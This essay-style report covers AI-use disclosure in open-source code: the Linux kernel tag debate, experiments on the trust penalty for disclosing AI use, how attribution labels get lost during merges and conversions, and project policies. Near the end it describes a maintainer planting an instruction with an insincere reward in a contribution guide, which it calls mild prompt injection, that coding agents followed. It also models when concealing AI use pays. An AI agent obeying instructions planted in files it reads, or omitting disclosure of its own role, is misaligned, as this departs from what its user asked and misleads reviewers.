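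This was consistent with what he had written in July, that AI is a tool like any other and that people who disagreed could make their own version of Linux, as Phoronix's *Linus Torvalds Reaffirms That Linux Is Not "Anti-AI"* reports. Calling AI a tool is a good argument against banning it, but Pinchart was asking for disclosure. The comparison with compilers also leaves out that maintainers trust a compiler to translate code correctly and don't normally read its output. They do have to read what an LLM writes, and some of them read it differently when they know where it came from.

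Treating AI as an ordinary tool is compatible with disclosing its use. In the 2025 discussion, Cook described an unwritten rule that contributors explain any complex tools they used, and Rostedt thought that contributors should certainly mention Coccinelle if it generated their patches.

Maintainers may need a label less if they can check every patch more closely. The kernel now has an AI review system called Sashiko. According to Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026), Kicinski explained in August that several models review each patch to try to filter out problems that the models invent. Sashiko can review patches whether or not they are labelled, but its reviews can't show whether the contributor understands the code, which is the condition Torvalds set.

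Levin's patch to drop the requirement was still an unmerged proposal on 16 October, according to Linuxiac, although some headlines suggested that the requirement had already gone. Several prominent maintainers supported the patch, and Hackaday wrote on 15 October that it seemed certain to go ahead. The patch would delete the requirement from the documentation and remove the checkpatch code that handles the tag. It would keep the guidelines on generated content, and contributors would still have to sign off under the DCO.

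### Back to the cover letter

The summit suggested that contributors describe their use of AI in the cover letter, which is where Ryabitsev had wanted it in July 2025. A single patch often has no cover letter, but its email has a space for comments that Git discards. This is an invented example, slightly simplified:

```
Subject: [PATCH] export: fix swapped day and month

The export code ignored the user's date setting.

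Assisted-by: LLM
Signed-off-by: Dana Reyes <dana@example.com>
---
An LLM wrote the first draft. I rewrote the error
handling and tested the result on two machines.

 export.c | 4 ++--
```

When the maintainer applies the patch, the text above the three dashes becomes the commit message. The two sentences below them stay in the email and its archived copies but don't enter the project's history.

Layton had argued for this in July because people can explain in a sentence how they used an LLM, which they can't do in a tag. Pinchart also preferred it, and pointed out that another large project, Kubernetes, requires disclosure but forbids AI trailers. Stoakes disagreed because people can spot a standard tag at once and search for it, which is harder with what he called "vague paragraphs". Ryabitsev's original suggestion might satisfy both sides. He was open to a standard line at the foot of the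 cover letter, which people could search for in the mailing-list archives.

Torvalds disclosed his use of AI in prose when he published experimental code in October, meant to speed up small reads of a file by many threads (parts of a program that run at the same time). According to Phoronix's *Linus Torvalds Working On A Hefty Linux Kernel Improvement With Claude Code*, he explained in the main patch message that Claude Code had written the code and test programs, carried out a review and drafted the message, all under his direction, and that the measurements came from his own machine. A reviewer learns far more from this than from "Assisted-by: LLM", including which results don't depend on what the model reported.

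Moving the information won't necessarily make more people provide it. Someone who left out a two-word tag can leave out a sentence just as easily, and an agent that doesn't read the rules won't know to suggest one. People who feared a lasting mark on their work may be more willing to write something that Git doesn't keep. But the share of kernel commits that declare AI assistance would probably drop sharply after the change, no matter how much contributors told their reviewers.

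## What it costs people to say they used AI

Fear of a backlash was one reason some kernel contributors left out the "Assisted-by" tag. To test whether such fears are justified, researchers have shown people the same work with and without a statement that AI helped make it. In most of these experiments, people who disclosed AI use got worse ratings. The clearest exception is a study of engineers, nearly all of whom used AI themselves.

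### Thirteen experiments on trust

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona published the best-known series of experiments on this in 2025. They ran thirteen experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, hiring managers, legal analysts and investors. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes some of the results. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

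Schilke and Reimann also tried gentler wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed the output, but trust still fell. It also fell among people who used AI often, and a positive view of technology reduced the effect only slightly (*Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you*, University of Arizona, 2025).

In a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann examined why disclosing AI use can lower trust. In the main experiment, 94 people imagined working at a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. One group saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the other saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 in the first group and 2.81 in the second. The results are consistent with disclosure making his way of working seem unusual,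 which then leads readers to doubt his commitment and sincerity.

If that is right, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes ordinary. But a dismissal letter is an extreme case, and someone who objects to using ChatGPT for one may not mind it in a bug fix.

### Identical code, lower-rated engineers

Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, asked 1,026 engineers to evaluate the same piece of Python code, which another engineer had supposedly written either with or without AI. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated that engineer's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

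Dataconomy (2025) reports that the average competence rating fell from 6.80 to 6.18 on an 11-point scale, an effect size (*d*) of 0.31. *d* is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.31 means that a randomly chosen rating from the AI group would be lower than one from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

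The penalty fell on the engineer, while the code's quality rating hardly changed (7.02 and 6.90, a difference that could easily be chance). *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports that Rae found something similar with written content. Readers trusted the text as much as before but thought its creator less qualified. A maintainer could therefore accept a labelled change and still think less of the person who sent it.

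Accounts of the experiment differ on whether men were penalized. Gai says in HR Reporter's *Competence penalty* that men's ratings stayed the same. But Dataconomy reports a drop of 0.41 points for men and 0.83 for women, and LeadDev, a site for engineering managers, reports drops of 6% and 13%. LeadDev also reports that men who did not use AI gave 26% lower ratings to women who did. Pringle (2026) reports that a think tank found the same bias against women when it ran a test with identical AI-made résumés.

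### No penalty at Microsoft

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with 447 Microsoft engineers in October and November 2025. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code. Two had commit messages ending with "AI was used to assist with code generation," and the other two had messages ending with "No AI was used in generating the code." The researchers also randomly varied the code author's job title.

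The AI sentence had almost no effect on how competent the author seemed (*d* = −0.07, which could easily be chance). With 1,788 reviews, the study was large enough to rule out a penalty as big as the one Acar and colleagues found. The author's job title mattered more, as reviewers rated junior authors lower than senior ones for identical code.

The most likely explanation for the different results is that 97.8% of the Microsoft engineers used AI to write code. The earlier experiment took place at a large Chinese technology company where only 41% of engineers had tried the company's AI tool in its first year, according to SSTI, an American organisation that follows innovation policy. Butler and colleagues point out that the penalty in that experiment came entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI (*d* = −0.46). It was close to zero among those who had (*d* = −0.02).

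This is hard to reconcile with Schilke and Reimann's finding that frequent users also penalise disclosure. One possible reason is that their participants judged tasks such as grading and design, where AI may still have seemed out of place to people who used it for other tasks.

The Microsoft result has limits. Some engineers may have missed the label, although 28 of 238 comments on AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the rest. The study also compared code labelled "AI" with code labelled "no AI", whereas most real commits without an AI label have no label about AI use at all. The AI label described AI as an assistant to a human author. Butler and colleagues cite a 2020 brain-imaging study by Huang and others in which engineers more often rejected patches they believed a machine had written alone. Reviewers might therefore treat a pull request from an agent account differently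 from a commit with a co-author line.

Approving code is also a different decision from rating its author. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how reviewers assess pull requests, notes that there is still little evidence on how approval differs between human and AI work.

### The same email, with and without a note

Atlassian, which sells software for office teams, ran an experiment in March and April 2026 with 961 American office workers. They all read the same email from an imaginary colleague, which summarized a business proposal. Some also read a note saying that AI had helped. Those who saw the note were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for an important project.

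Atlassian's headline result is that participants rated the colleague "10x lazier", but a very low starting figure can make a multiple that large, so the 24 points are more informative.

The reason the colleague gave for using AI made some difference. When the colleague wrote that AI had saved time, 43% would recommend them, compared with 51% when the colleague wrote that it had helped support the team and client. Both figures were well below the rate for a colleague who didn't mention AI.

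The laziness penalty almost disappeared among participants whose workplaces celebrate AI use. This agrees with the Microsoft result, but Atlassian could not assign people to workplaces at random. People who like AI may choose to work at such companies, so the company culture may not explain why they were more lenient.

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) tested news stories on 40 readers and found that trust fell with detailed disclosures but not with one-line ones. The sample is small and the readers were not reviewing code, but the result is a reason for caution about schemes such as role tags, which give reviewers more useful information and also give other readers more to object to.

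### What 14,300 commits can't show

Kraishan (2025), in *The AI Attribution Paradox*, studied real projects instead. He searched GitHub for commit messages that mentioned AI tools and collected 14,300 commits from 7,393 repositories, dated 2023 to 2025. Using patterns of words, he sorted them into four groups:

- **Explicit** (29.5%): the message credits AI with the work, as in "generated by Copilot".
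- **Implicit** (1.0%): it acknowledges help, as in "ChatGPT helped".
- **Mention only** (64.8%): it names a tool without crediting it, as in "Adding Copilot support".
- **None** (4.8%): it has no AI keyword.

Kraishan concludes that nearly all developers in the sample use AI but fewer than a third say so clearly, which he calls a paradox. The evidence doesn't support this conclusion, because he found the commits by searching for AI keywords. The 95.2% that mention AI therefore reflect the search, not how many developers use AI. A developer who writes "Adding Copilot support" in a commit message may also have written the code without AI.

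Explicit credit was far more common for Claude (80.5%) than for Copilot (9.0%). Kraishan attributes this to different cultures around the tools, but a simpler explanation is that Claude Code adds a label by default.

He then looked at how others responded to the commits that he could link to a pull request. He compared 311 with explicit credit against 2,897 that only mentioned a tool. The first group averaged 3.68 comments and the second 3.05, a difference of 21%. Comments in the first group were also more likely to contain a question (38.4% compared with 31.2%), the basis for his claim that explicit credit brings 23% more questions. Both effects are small (*d* of 0.08 and 0.18). The tone was close to neutral in both groups, and the number of formal reviews didn't differ significantly.

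These figures can't show that the label caused the extra comments. Contributors choose which changes to label, and they may more often label larger or riskier ones, which would attract questions anyway. The two groups also used different tools, and the tool predicted the response much better than the type of credit did. Pull requests that named Claude had some of the lowest shares of questions, even though Claude users gave explicit credit most often.

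Kraishan couldn't compare labelled with unlabelled AI work, which is the comparison that would matter most, because a keyword search doesn't find AI work whose author never mentions AI. He also says he limited the sample to projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks), yet 92.8% of the commits come from projects with fewer.

If labels do lead to more questions, that may be their purpose. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) describes disclosure rules as a way for maintainers to decide how closely to look at a contribution. A few extra questions are a burden on the sender but could help the project.

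PeskyPotato (2026), in *Thoughts on disclosing AI usage through commits*, favours labels because they help him avoid projects that rely heavily on AI. A project that labels its work honestly could therefore lose users and contributors like him without receiving any critical comments.

### From a penalty to concealment

A penalty for disclosure gives people a reason to hide their use of AI, but they may still disclose it. In a separate Atlassian survey of 1,006 workers, nearly 80% said they were open with managers and colleagues about using it. The Microsoft engineers also said they were comfortable with disclosure. However, people who hide their AI use might not admit it in a survey.

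Freelancers seem more guarded. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) found that 16 freelancers (39%) disclosed AI use only if a client asked, and three (7%) avoided disclosing it at all. Their reasons included fear of losing trust or future contracts, but some thought the client didn't need to know which tool they had used.

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment in which workers followed an AI tool's recommendations less when evaluators could see how much they relied on it, even though this made their results worse. Evaluators penalised workers slightly more for following three additional recommendations than for giving one wrong answer. The experiment doesn't show whether workers would also have removed a label disclosing their AI use if they could.

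None of these studies measured label removal directly. The nearest evidence is Zarzycki's finding that some projects tell their agents to leave AI credit out of commit messages. Those projects may simply dislike free advertising or clutter, with no intent to deceive. A direct measurement would have to compare the agent's original message with the one the sender shared, but the original normally stays on the sender's computer. This comparison would also miss people who turn the label off in advance.

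### When hiding pays

According to Schilke and Reimann, people lose the most trust when a third party exposes AI use that they had kept quiet. Whether someone keeps more trust by hiding AI use therefore depends on how likely they are to be found out, as well as how much trust they would lose by disclosing it or by being exposed.

Suppose Dana Reyes has an agent write a change. If she labels it, the maintainer leaves it until last and she loses two days. If she removes the label and the maintainer finds out, he rejects the change and she loses ten days. If he doesn't find out, she loses nothing.

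expected cost of hiding = chance of discovery × 10 days

If there is a 5% chance that someone finds out, she loses half a day on average by hiding her use of AI, compared with two days by disclosing it. At 40%, hiding it loses her four days on average. The two options are equal at 20%, which is the two days lost by disclosing divided by the ten days lost if she is caught.

Hiding an agent's work can lose more time than labelling it when someone does so repeatedly. If Dana hides an agent's work in 20 changes, each with a separate 5% chance of discovery, the chance that the maintainer catches at least one is about 64%. If he then goes back over all 20 and she loses ten days for each, her expected loss is about 128 days, compared with 40 days for labelling everything. But if he never checks her earlier work, she can still expect to lose less time by hiding the agent's work than by labelling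 it.

Nobody has good figures for how likely undisclosed AI use is to be discovered. The chance may be low in everyday messages, where people remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use, according to PsyPost. Maintainers catch some unlabelled AI code. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that only 13.9% of the pull requests that maintainers identified as low-quality AI work disclosed AI use from the start. The study covers only cases that maintainers noticed, so it can't show how many they missed.

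The trade-off also differs between women and men. In the experiment with Python code, disclosing AI use lowered women's ratings by 0.83 points and men's by 0.41. If being caught hiding it lowered anyone's rating by two points (an invented figure), women would expect a better rating from hiding it whenever the chance of discovery was below about 42%, but men only when it was below about 21%. Labels would then undercount women's use of AI more than men's.

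A project can change these incentives by penalizing disclosure less or concealment more. The JavaScript project Deno has tried to do both. According to *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), it promises no penalty for using AI tools but rejects pull requests that it suspects of undisclosed AI use. If maintainers keep that promise, Dana has nothing to gain by hiding AI use. But because Deno acts on suspicion, someone who used no AI could lose a contribution for writing in a style that looks generated.

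Schilke and Reimann argue that mandatory disclosure needs firm enforcement, since otherwise only the people who comply are penalized. The kernel project had the same problem. Enforcement doesn't remove the penalty, though, so a project that can't reliably check for AI use may do better to reduce the penalty for disclosing it.

### When a label is worth having

Some people instead have an incentive to say they used AI. Atlassian found that participants at companies that celebrate AI use rated colleagues who disclosed it as more efficient than those who didn't mention it. Molly Sands, who leads Atlassian's research group, says that in her part of the technology industry, it is people who don't use AI who have to explain themselves. A lecturer in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) would not tell AI-loving colleagues about a failed experiment with AI. If people mention only their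 successes, AI will seem more useful than it is.

An employer could give people a reason to add AI labels by rewarding AI use and measuring it by the number of labelled commits. Suppose Ola Lind gets a bonus if at least half of his 100 commits this quarter have an AI label. An agent writes 30 of them. He writes another 20 himself and asks the agent to correct a comment in each before he commits it, which brings him to 50%. Every label is true in the sense that an agent took part, but his employer now overestimates how much of his work agents do. He could also type the co-author line by hand on commits that no agent worked on.

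None of these experiments looked for overstated labels, so how often they occur is unknown. An employer could avoid the problem by rewarding the quality of the work, regardless of how it is labelled.

Both incentives can affect the same person. Ola might keep the label on at work, where it counts towards his bonus, and turn it off for a volunteer project whose maintainers distrust AI. A higher share of AI-labelled commits in company repositories would then be partly due to who was reading the commits.

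## One labelled change followed through merging, forwarding and conversion

Labels also disappear by accident. Merging a branch or forwarding an email often creates a new item from an old one, and the new item may not include the label.

Suppose Dana Reyes has an agent on her computer repair the dates in an export script. The agent uses her Git settings, so she is the author of all three of its commits:

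```
A  Fix swapped day and month
   Co-authored-by: Example Agent <agent@example.com>

B  Add tests for both date formats
   Co-authored-by: Example Agent <agent@example.com>

C  Correct the error message
```

The agent left the trailer off the third commit, so the disclosure rate on this branch is two in three. Dana opens a pull request, and how Ola Lind merges it determines what later readers find.

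### Merge, rebase and cherry-pick

An ordinary merge preserves every commit from the branch and adds a merge commit that joins the branch to the project, according to GitHub's *Pull request merges*. A, B and C keep their IDs and messages. The project gains four commits, two of them labelled, so the declared share is 50% counting the merge commit and 67% without it.

If Ola chooses "Rebase and merge", GitHub adds the three commits one by one without a merge commit. It always gives them new IDs and updates the committer. The documentation mentions no change to the messages, so both trailers should survive. A cryptographic signature on an old commit won't be valid for the new one, because it covers data that has changed. A rebased commit by Copilot would still name the agent but lack the original signature that supported that claim.

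Cherry-picking copies chosen commits to another branch, for instance to bring a fix to an older version of a program. Git records each copied change as a new commit with the original message, and the `-x` option adds a line identifying the original commit. If Ola copies only A, its label goes with it, but if he copies only C, the older version gets an agent's change without a label. A reader who followed the `-x` line back to C would find no label there either, and could infer an agent's involvement only from the neighbouring commits on that branch.

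### What a squash keeps

A squash merge replaces A, B and C with one commit, which needs a new message. On the command line, Git's squash option prepares the combined files but doesn't make the commit, so whoever makes it chooses the message. GitHub and GitLab draft a message from a template.

On GitHub, the project chooses the template. GitHub's *New options for controlling the default commit message* (2022) lists the choices. For a pull request with several commits, the draft can contain:

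- the pull request's title and a list of its commits (the default)
- the title alone
- the title and the pull request's description

If the pull request has only one commit, the merged commit uses that commit's title and message by default, so a trailer survives. The same project can therefore keep the label on a pull request with one commit and lose it on one with several.

GitHub also credits every commit author in the pull request as a co-author of the squash commit, a change it announced in *Improved attribution when squashing commits* (2019). Copilot gets this credit because it is the author of its own commits. Dana's agent is not an author, and the announcement doesn't mention co-author lines already in the commit messages, so GitHub may copy those too but doesn't guarantee it.

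Projects that use the pull request description ignore the commit messages. LLVM, a large collection of compiler tools, works this way, and its *Extend docs on GitHub's "squash and merge"* (2025) was written because many contributors didn't know this. Someone who labels every commit but not the description would lose all the labels. Dana could avoid this by putting the trailer on the last line of her description.

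Ola can still edit the draft before he confirms the merge, and he may delete the co-author lines just to keep the history tidy. Dana can't stop him unless she has write access and does the merge herself. Software can also remove the lines without anyone looking at the message. If a script merges the pull request and supplies its own message, GitHub doesn't use the template. Mergify's *Declarative commit_message_format for merge commits* (2026) describes a setting in a tool that merges pull requests automatically. If a project chooses an empty body and doesn't add the optional co-author trailers, every merge would drop the label.

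GitLab's default is stricter. According to GitLab's *Commit message templates*, a squash commit gets only the title of the merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request), so both of Dana's labels are lost. A project can add variables to the template, but they don't all help:

- `%{co_authored_by}` lists the authors of up to 100 recent commits. Dana is the only author here, so it doesn't add the agent.
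- `%{all_commits}` copies the messages of up to 100 recent commits, so the text of both labels survives.
- `%{first_commit}` copies the first commit's full message. That preserves the label on A, but it would preserve nothing if C had come first.

A user's GitLab feature request, *Include Co-authored-by lines from MR commits in squash commit message*, reports this loss and gives Claude Code as an example. It proposes that GitLab collect the existing lines, remove duplicates and add the rest to the squash message. In another GitLab request, *Support Full Suite of git trailers in template variables*, a customer who keeps audit information in trailers calls the result "an unexpected loss of data". The customer worked around it by editing the message by hand or squashing on their own computer.

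Squashing can also make AI work look more common than it is. Suppose a project accepts ten pull requests of three commits each, and an agent made one labelled commit in each pull request. Without squashing, 10 of the 30 commits (33%) have a label. If the project squashes each pull request into one commit, the share is 100% if it keeps the labels and zero if it drops them. The August scan left out merge commits to make projects with different merging habits comparable, but that doesn't correct for the effect of squashing.

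### Text that survives in the wrong place

Suppose Ola's project copies all the commit messages into the squash and adds a line for the reviewer. The result might look like this:

```
Fix dates in export

* Fix swapped day and month

Co-authored-by: Example Agent <agent@example.com>

* Add tests for both date formats

Co-authored-by: Example Agent <agent@example.com>

* Correct the error message

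Reviewed-by: Ola Lind <ola@example.com>
```

A person reading the message can find both labels, as can a script that searches the whole text. Git's trailer parser finds only the one naming the reviewer, because it reads only the last paragraph. In a discussion on Git's mailing list, Hu considered this rule acceptable because ordinary prose can contain a line that happens to look like a trailer.

Hosting services have had to work around the rule. *Append to existing trailers in generated squash commit message* (2021) changed Gitea, a rival to GitHub that people can run themselves, so that when a description already ends in trailers, Gitea adds its own to the same group in the squash message. GitLab had the opposite problem, since its templates could remove a blank line that the trailers needed. Stankowski's *Merge/squash commit templates* fixed this by making GitLab keep more of those lines.

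A row of three dashes can also hide a label. People often type one to draw a horizontal line in a pull request's description, and may put the AI notice below it. If that description becomes the commit message, Git's trailer command by default treats the dashes as the end of the message and ignores any trailer below them.

A label can be lost when someone starts writing their own commit message. GitLab lets reviewers suggest exact changes, which the sender can apply with a button, and drafts a commit message that credits the reviewers as co-authors. GitLab's *Keep co-authorship when edititing commit message when applying suggestions* reports that the whole draft, including the co-author lines, disappears once the user starts typing a different message.

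### Notes stay with the old commit

Line records such as Git AI's are more fragile because Git AI keeps them outside the commit, in a Git note. Git stores notes on a separate branch, as files named after the IDs of the commits they describe. If Ola rebases A, the new commit has a new ID with no note under it, and the old note remains under the old ID. Git's command for tidying notes would delete the old note once the old commit became unreachable.

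Git can copy notes when someone amends or rebases a commit. Copying is on by default, but it does nothing until the user sets `notes.rewriteRef`, which specifies the notes to copy and has no default value. In the mailing-list exchange *git notes are not copied during rebase* (Kiesel and Szeder, 2016), Kiesel had explicitly turned copying on and still lost his notes, and Szeder pointed him to the missing setting. The manual for Git 2.54, from May 2026, still describes the same behaviour.

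The automatic copying doesn't cover cherry-picks or squash merges. For those, a person or a tool has to run a separate copy command. Dana's settings also don't apply when Ola clicks a button on GitHub, because GitHub then rewrites the commits on its own servers.

A tool sometimes has to recalculate the line ranges in a record instead of just copying them. If the note for A credits the agent with lines 11 to 16 and B inserts five lines above them, the same code is at lines 16 to 21 after the squash. When Git combines notes during a rewrite, it puts one after the other by default, which would leave the old line numbers in place.

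Notes also aren't included when someone downloads a project in the ordinary way, though branches are. Each user has to configure Git to fetch the notes. Kuhlmann (2023), in *Git Commit Notes (fetching/pushing)*, wanted to do this once for all repositories instead of separately in each. The August scan didn't fetch Git AI's notes, so it would have found no labelled commits in a project that recorded its AI work only there.

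Git AI can write the replacement note on a computer where it is installed, but a merge on a hosting service needs something to write it there. Agent Trace's optional hash of a range's text might still match after a squash if nobody has edited the range, but the reader first has to find the old record.

In projects that send changes by email, Git can print a note below the three dashes in a patch, so the note reaches the reviewer but not the project's history.

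### Keeping a copy, and counting the losses

A project can copy its labels elsewhere before it squashes its commits. Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* gives a script for putting them into build provenance, a signed record of how a finished program was made. During the build, the script collects the "Assisted-by" trailers from commits on the branch that aren't yet on the main one, and stores them in a separate field. Software that doesn't support the field can ignore it. The signature ties the record to a particular build, but it can't show that the labels were true.

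The script would miss both of Dana's labels because they are co-author lines. It also records an empty list if the build runs on the main branch after the merge, because no commits are left in the range. A reader could easily take that to mean that no AI was involved.

None of Khosravani and Mockus's census, the August scan, and Quispe and Xu's work measured how many labels merging removes, but the last of these suggests that it could be measured. Quispe and Xu needed the changed files for 3,151,624 commits, some of which no longer belonged to any branch because people had rewritten the history. They requested those commits from GitHub by ID and got records for all but 88 of the total.

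A study of label loss could compare the commits in each pull request with what reached the main branch. It would need a separate count of labels that survive as text but that software can no longer parse, and it would miss labels that somebody removed before uploading the work.

### A report leaves its file

Documents go through similar changes. Suppose the agent also writes a ten-page report as a Word file (DOCX) with three labels: a sentence in the first paragraph, a line in the footer of every page, and a custom file property. The rest of this example is inferred from how the formats and programs usually work, and individual programs differ.

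The agent copies the report's text into an email to Ola, and its mail software adds the invented header "X-AI-Generated: yes". The email includes the opening sentence if the agent copies the first paragraph. It omits the page footer, which Word keeps apart from the main text, and the property, which belongs to the file. Attaching the file would have preserved the sentence, footer and property.

Ola forwards the email to a colleague. His mail program starts a new message and quotes the old text, usually under a few lines that give the original sender, date and subject. It doesn't normally copy unfamiliar headers, so his colleague's filter won't find the label header. Forwarding the email as an attachment would keep the header inside the attached copy, but a filter that checks only the outer message would still miss it. The opening sentence survives unless Ola trims the quotation. If he adds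 three paragraphs of his own above it, his colleague can't tell from the label whether an agent wrote those too.

Dana converts the Word file to PDF. Both visible notices survive because the conversion reproduces the page. The property survives only if the converter copies it, and printing to a PDF usually keeps only what would appear on paper. Some organisations also strip properties from files before sending them out, to protect personal information, which would remove the AI label too.

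Finally, someone pastes the report into a web form, such as a grant application. A plain text box accepts only characters, so the file property is lost. Text copied from the Word file leaves out the footer, but text copied from the PDF often includes it, since a PDF may not separate the footer from the rest of the page. The notice then appears in the middle of the application, once for every page copied. If the form has a length limit, a notice at the end is cut off first, which is a good reason to put it at the top.

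A visible notice can also outlast the text it describes. If Ola rewrites everything in the report except the first paragraph, the sentence there about the agent remains, even though the rest of the text is now his.

### Which labels survive

In the first table, D means documented, O means observed by a user, and I means inferred. The table covers the case where a person opened the pull request and nobody edits the messages.

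| Label | Merge commit | Rebase | Cherry-pick | Squash on GitHub | Squash on GitLab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-author trailer | Kept (D) | Kept (I) | Kept (D) | Depends on the template (D) | Lost by default (D, O) |
| Agent as commit author | Kept (D) | Kept (I) | Kept (I) | Becomes a co-author (D) | Lost unless the template lists authors (D) |
| Text in the pull request's description | Not in the history by default (D) | Not in the history (I) | Not in the history (I) | Kept if the template uses it (D) | Kept if the template uses it (D) |
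| Git note | Still attached (I) | Left behind unless configured (D, O) | Left behind (I) | Left behind (I) | Left behind (I) |

Every entry in the second table is inferred. A dash means that the label isn't there to begin with.

| Label | Copied into an email | Email forwarded | DOCX converted to PDF | Pasted into a web form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the text | Kept if selected | Kept unless trimmed | Kept | Kept if selected |
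| Page footer | Lost | – | Kept | Lost from DOCX, often kept from PDF |
| Email header | – | Lost unless forwarded as an attachment | – | Lost |
| Custom file property | Lost | – | Depends on the converter | Lost |

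## Pull requests from senders who do not label

Many pull requests made with an agent have no label even before merging, because the sender turned labelling off, didn't know that the project wanted it, or preferred not to mention the agent. A project can ask these senders to label their work, ask the agent to do it instead, or try to recognise an agent's work without a label.

### What projects ask of people

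Most projects don't ask contributors to disclose AI use. Hora and Robbes count 60 policies that require disclosure, covering only 6% of the popular projects they examined. That count is slightly too high, because it includes Electron, a toolkit for desktop apps, whose policy only encourages disclosure.

Rules requiring a person to oversee the work are more common, appearing in 88 of the 118 AI policies in the study. Four policies tell contributors that they don't have to disclose AI use. One of these, from the database project ClickHouse, compares AI to an operating system or a keyboard. Another 26 policies discourage or forbid AI use. An honest label may get a pull request to one of those 26 projects closed, so contributors who use AI anyway have a strong reason to omit the label.

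The LLVM compiler project requires human review and a label. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* cites a rise in "nuisance contributions" made with LLMs during 2025 as the reason for the policy. According to Phoronix's *LLVM Adopts "Human In The Loop" Policy For AI/Tool-Assisted Contributions*, contributors may use any tool, but they must read all the generated code and text before asking anyone else to review it, and be able to answer questions about it. If a substantial amount of the contribution came from a tool, they must note this in the pull request's description, the commit message or wherever authorship normally appears. The label is meant to help reviewers, not to track which parts of the code came from a tool.

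The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, wants labels for tracking. It argues that project leaders can't make good decisions about AI unless they can survey which contributions had help from it, and how much. It asks for the system's name, its version and a short description of its role, in a machine-readable form in the commit log. The policy of OpenInfra, the foundation behind the OpenStack cloud software, also puts a machine-readable label in the commit. As with the kernel's tag, missing labels harm the kind of survey the Conservancy wants more than they harm reviews like LLVM's.

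According to Help Net Security's *Best practices for AI in open-source work*, the Conservancy also wants even projects with zero tolerance for AI to answer AI-assisted work as courteously as they would an inadequate first patch. This could encourage disclosure, since a polite refusal is much easier for an honest sender to take than a public scolding.

Some policies set different rules for code and conversation. web-platform-tests' *Policy for LLM (AI) Use*, which governs a shared set of tests for web browsers, only encourages people to describe significant AI help in the commit message. It is stricter about issues, pull-request descriptions and replies, where people should write the main text themselves and must clearly label any generated text and set it apart from the rest. The project may ban contributors who repeatedly ignore these rules.

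### Asking the agent

All of these rules depend on a person reading and following them. A few projects also address the agent. In their contribution guide, the maintainers of Terraform, a tool for managing cloud servers, ask LLM agents and people who submit through one to disclose in the pull request's title that an agent was involved. In return they offer "expedited processing", according to Hora and Robbes.

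Glama's *Open Source Has a Bot Problem* (2026) describes a maintainer's test of a similar request in March 2026. He maintains awesome-mcp-servers, a popular list of programs that connect AI models to outside tools, and had closed more than 2,000 pull requests by hand in a year. Early in 2026, the number of pull requests rose from a handful a day to 20, 50 or more, many of them mechanical in tone. He added a note to the project's contribution guide telling automated agents to put three robot emoji at the end of their pull request titles, and promised to fast-track the pull requests of those that did.

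In the next 24 hours, 21 of 40 new pull requests had the emoji. The maintainer guessed that agents had also written 8 of the other 19. If he is right, agents wrote 29 of the 40 and labelled 21 of them, a disclosure rate of 72%. They would also have written 42% of the unlabelled pull requests.

The guess of 8 could easily be wrong, but if every emoji came from an agent, the disclosure rate that day was at least 53% (21 in 40). However, a person who read the promise might have added the emoji to get through the queue faster. The result also comes from a single day on one project, a list of links. Such lists attract far more automated submissions than a compiler does.

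Still, these senders had probably not planned to disclose anything. An agent may label itself anyway because it takes instructions from the contribution guide as well as from the sender. Suppose someone tells an agent to submit their program to every suitable list. The agent opens the contribution guide, which the sender may never have opened, to check the list's requirements. The guide's text then becomes part of the language model's input, alongside the sender's request. Nothing leads the model to treat the emoji differently from a rule about alphabetical order. Adding them takes no effort, and the agent has no reputation to protect.

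This is a mild form of prompt injection, in which someone other than the user plants text that changes what a model does. The maintainer made a reasonable request in plain view, but he added an insincere promise to get agents to comply. He now uses the absence of the emoji to identify pull requests written by people, and handles those first.

That may make the trick hard to repeat. Once senders learn that the emoji move their pull requests to the back of the queue, they have a reason to stop their agents from adding the emoji. AI companies also try to make their models resistant to prompt injection, and a model that ignores suspicious promises in other people's files might ignore this one too. Senders and AI companies would have less reason to resist if a project kept its promise, or stated a rule without offering a reward.

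A sender can easily override the request. They can tell the agent never to mention AI, as some projects already do in their instruction files, or let the agent write the code and then open the pull request by hand. Editing the title afterwards works less well, because GitHub shows the old title on the page.

Some agents never see the request. In *add LLM section to CONTRIBUTING.md* (2026), a proposal to Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software, one member objected that LLM bots don't read the contribution guide. Some do, given the 21 pull requests with emoji, but two agents in Levin's informal test on the kernel missed the rules until he put a pointer to them in `AGENTS.md`. A request to agents probably works best in a file they look for by default.

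### Telling five agents apart

If neither the sender nor the agent labels a pull request, the maintainer has to judge its origin from the work itself. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) tested whether software could tell which agent had written a pull request. The study took 33,580 pull requests by Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, and trained a classifier on 41 features, including commit message length, the number of links in the description and the density of code comments.

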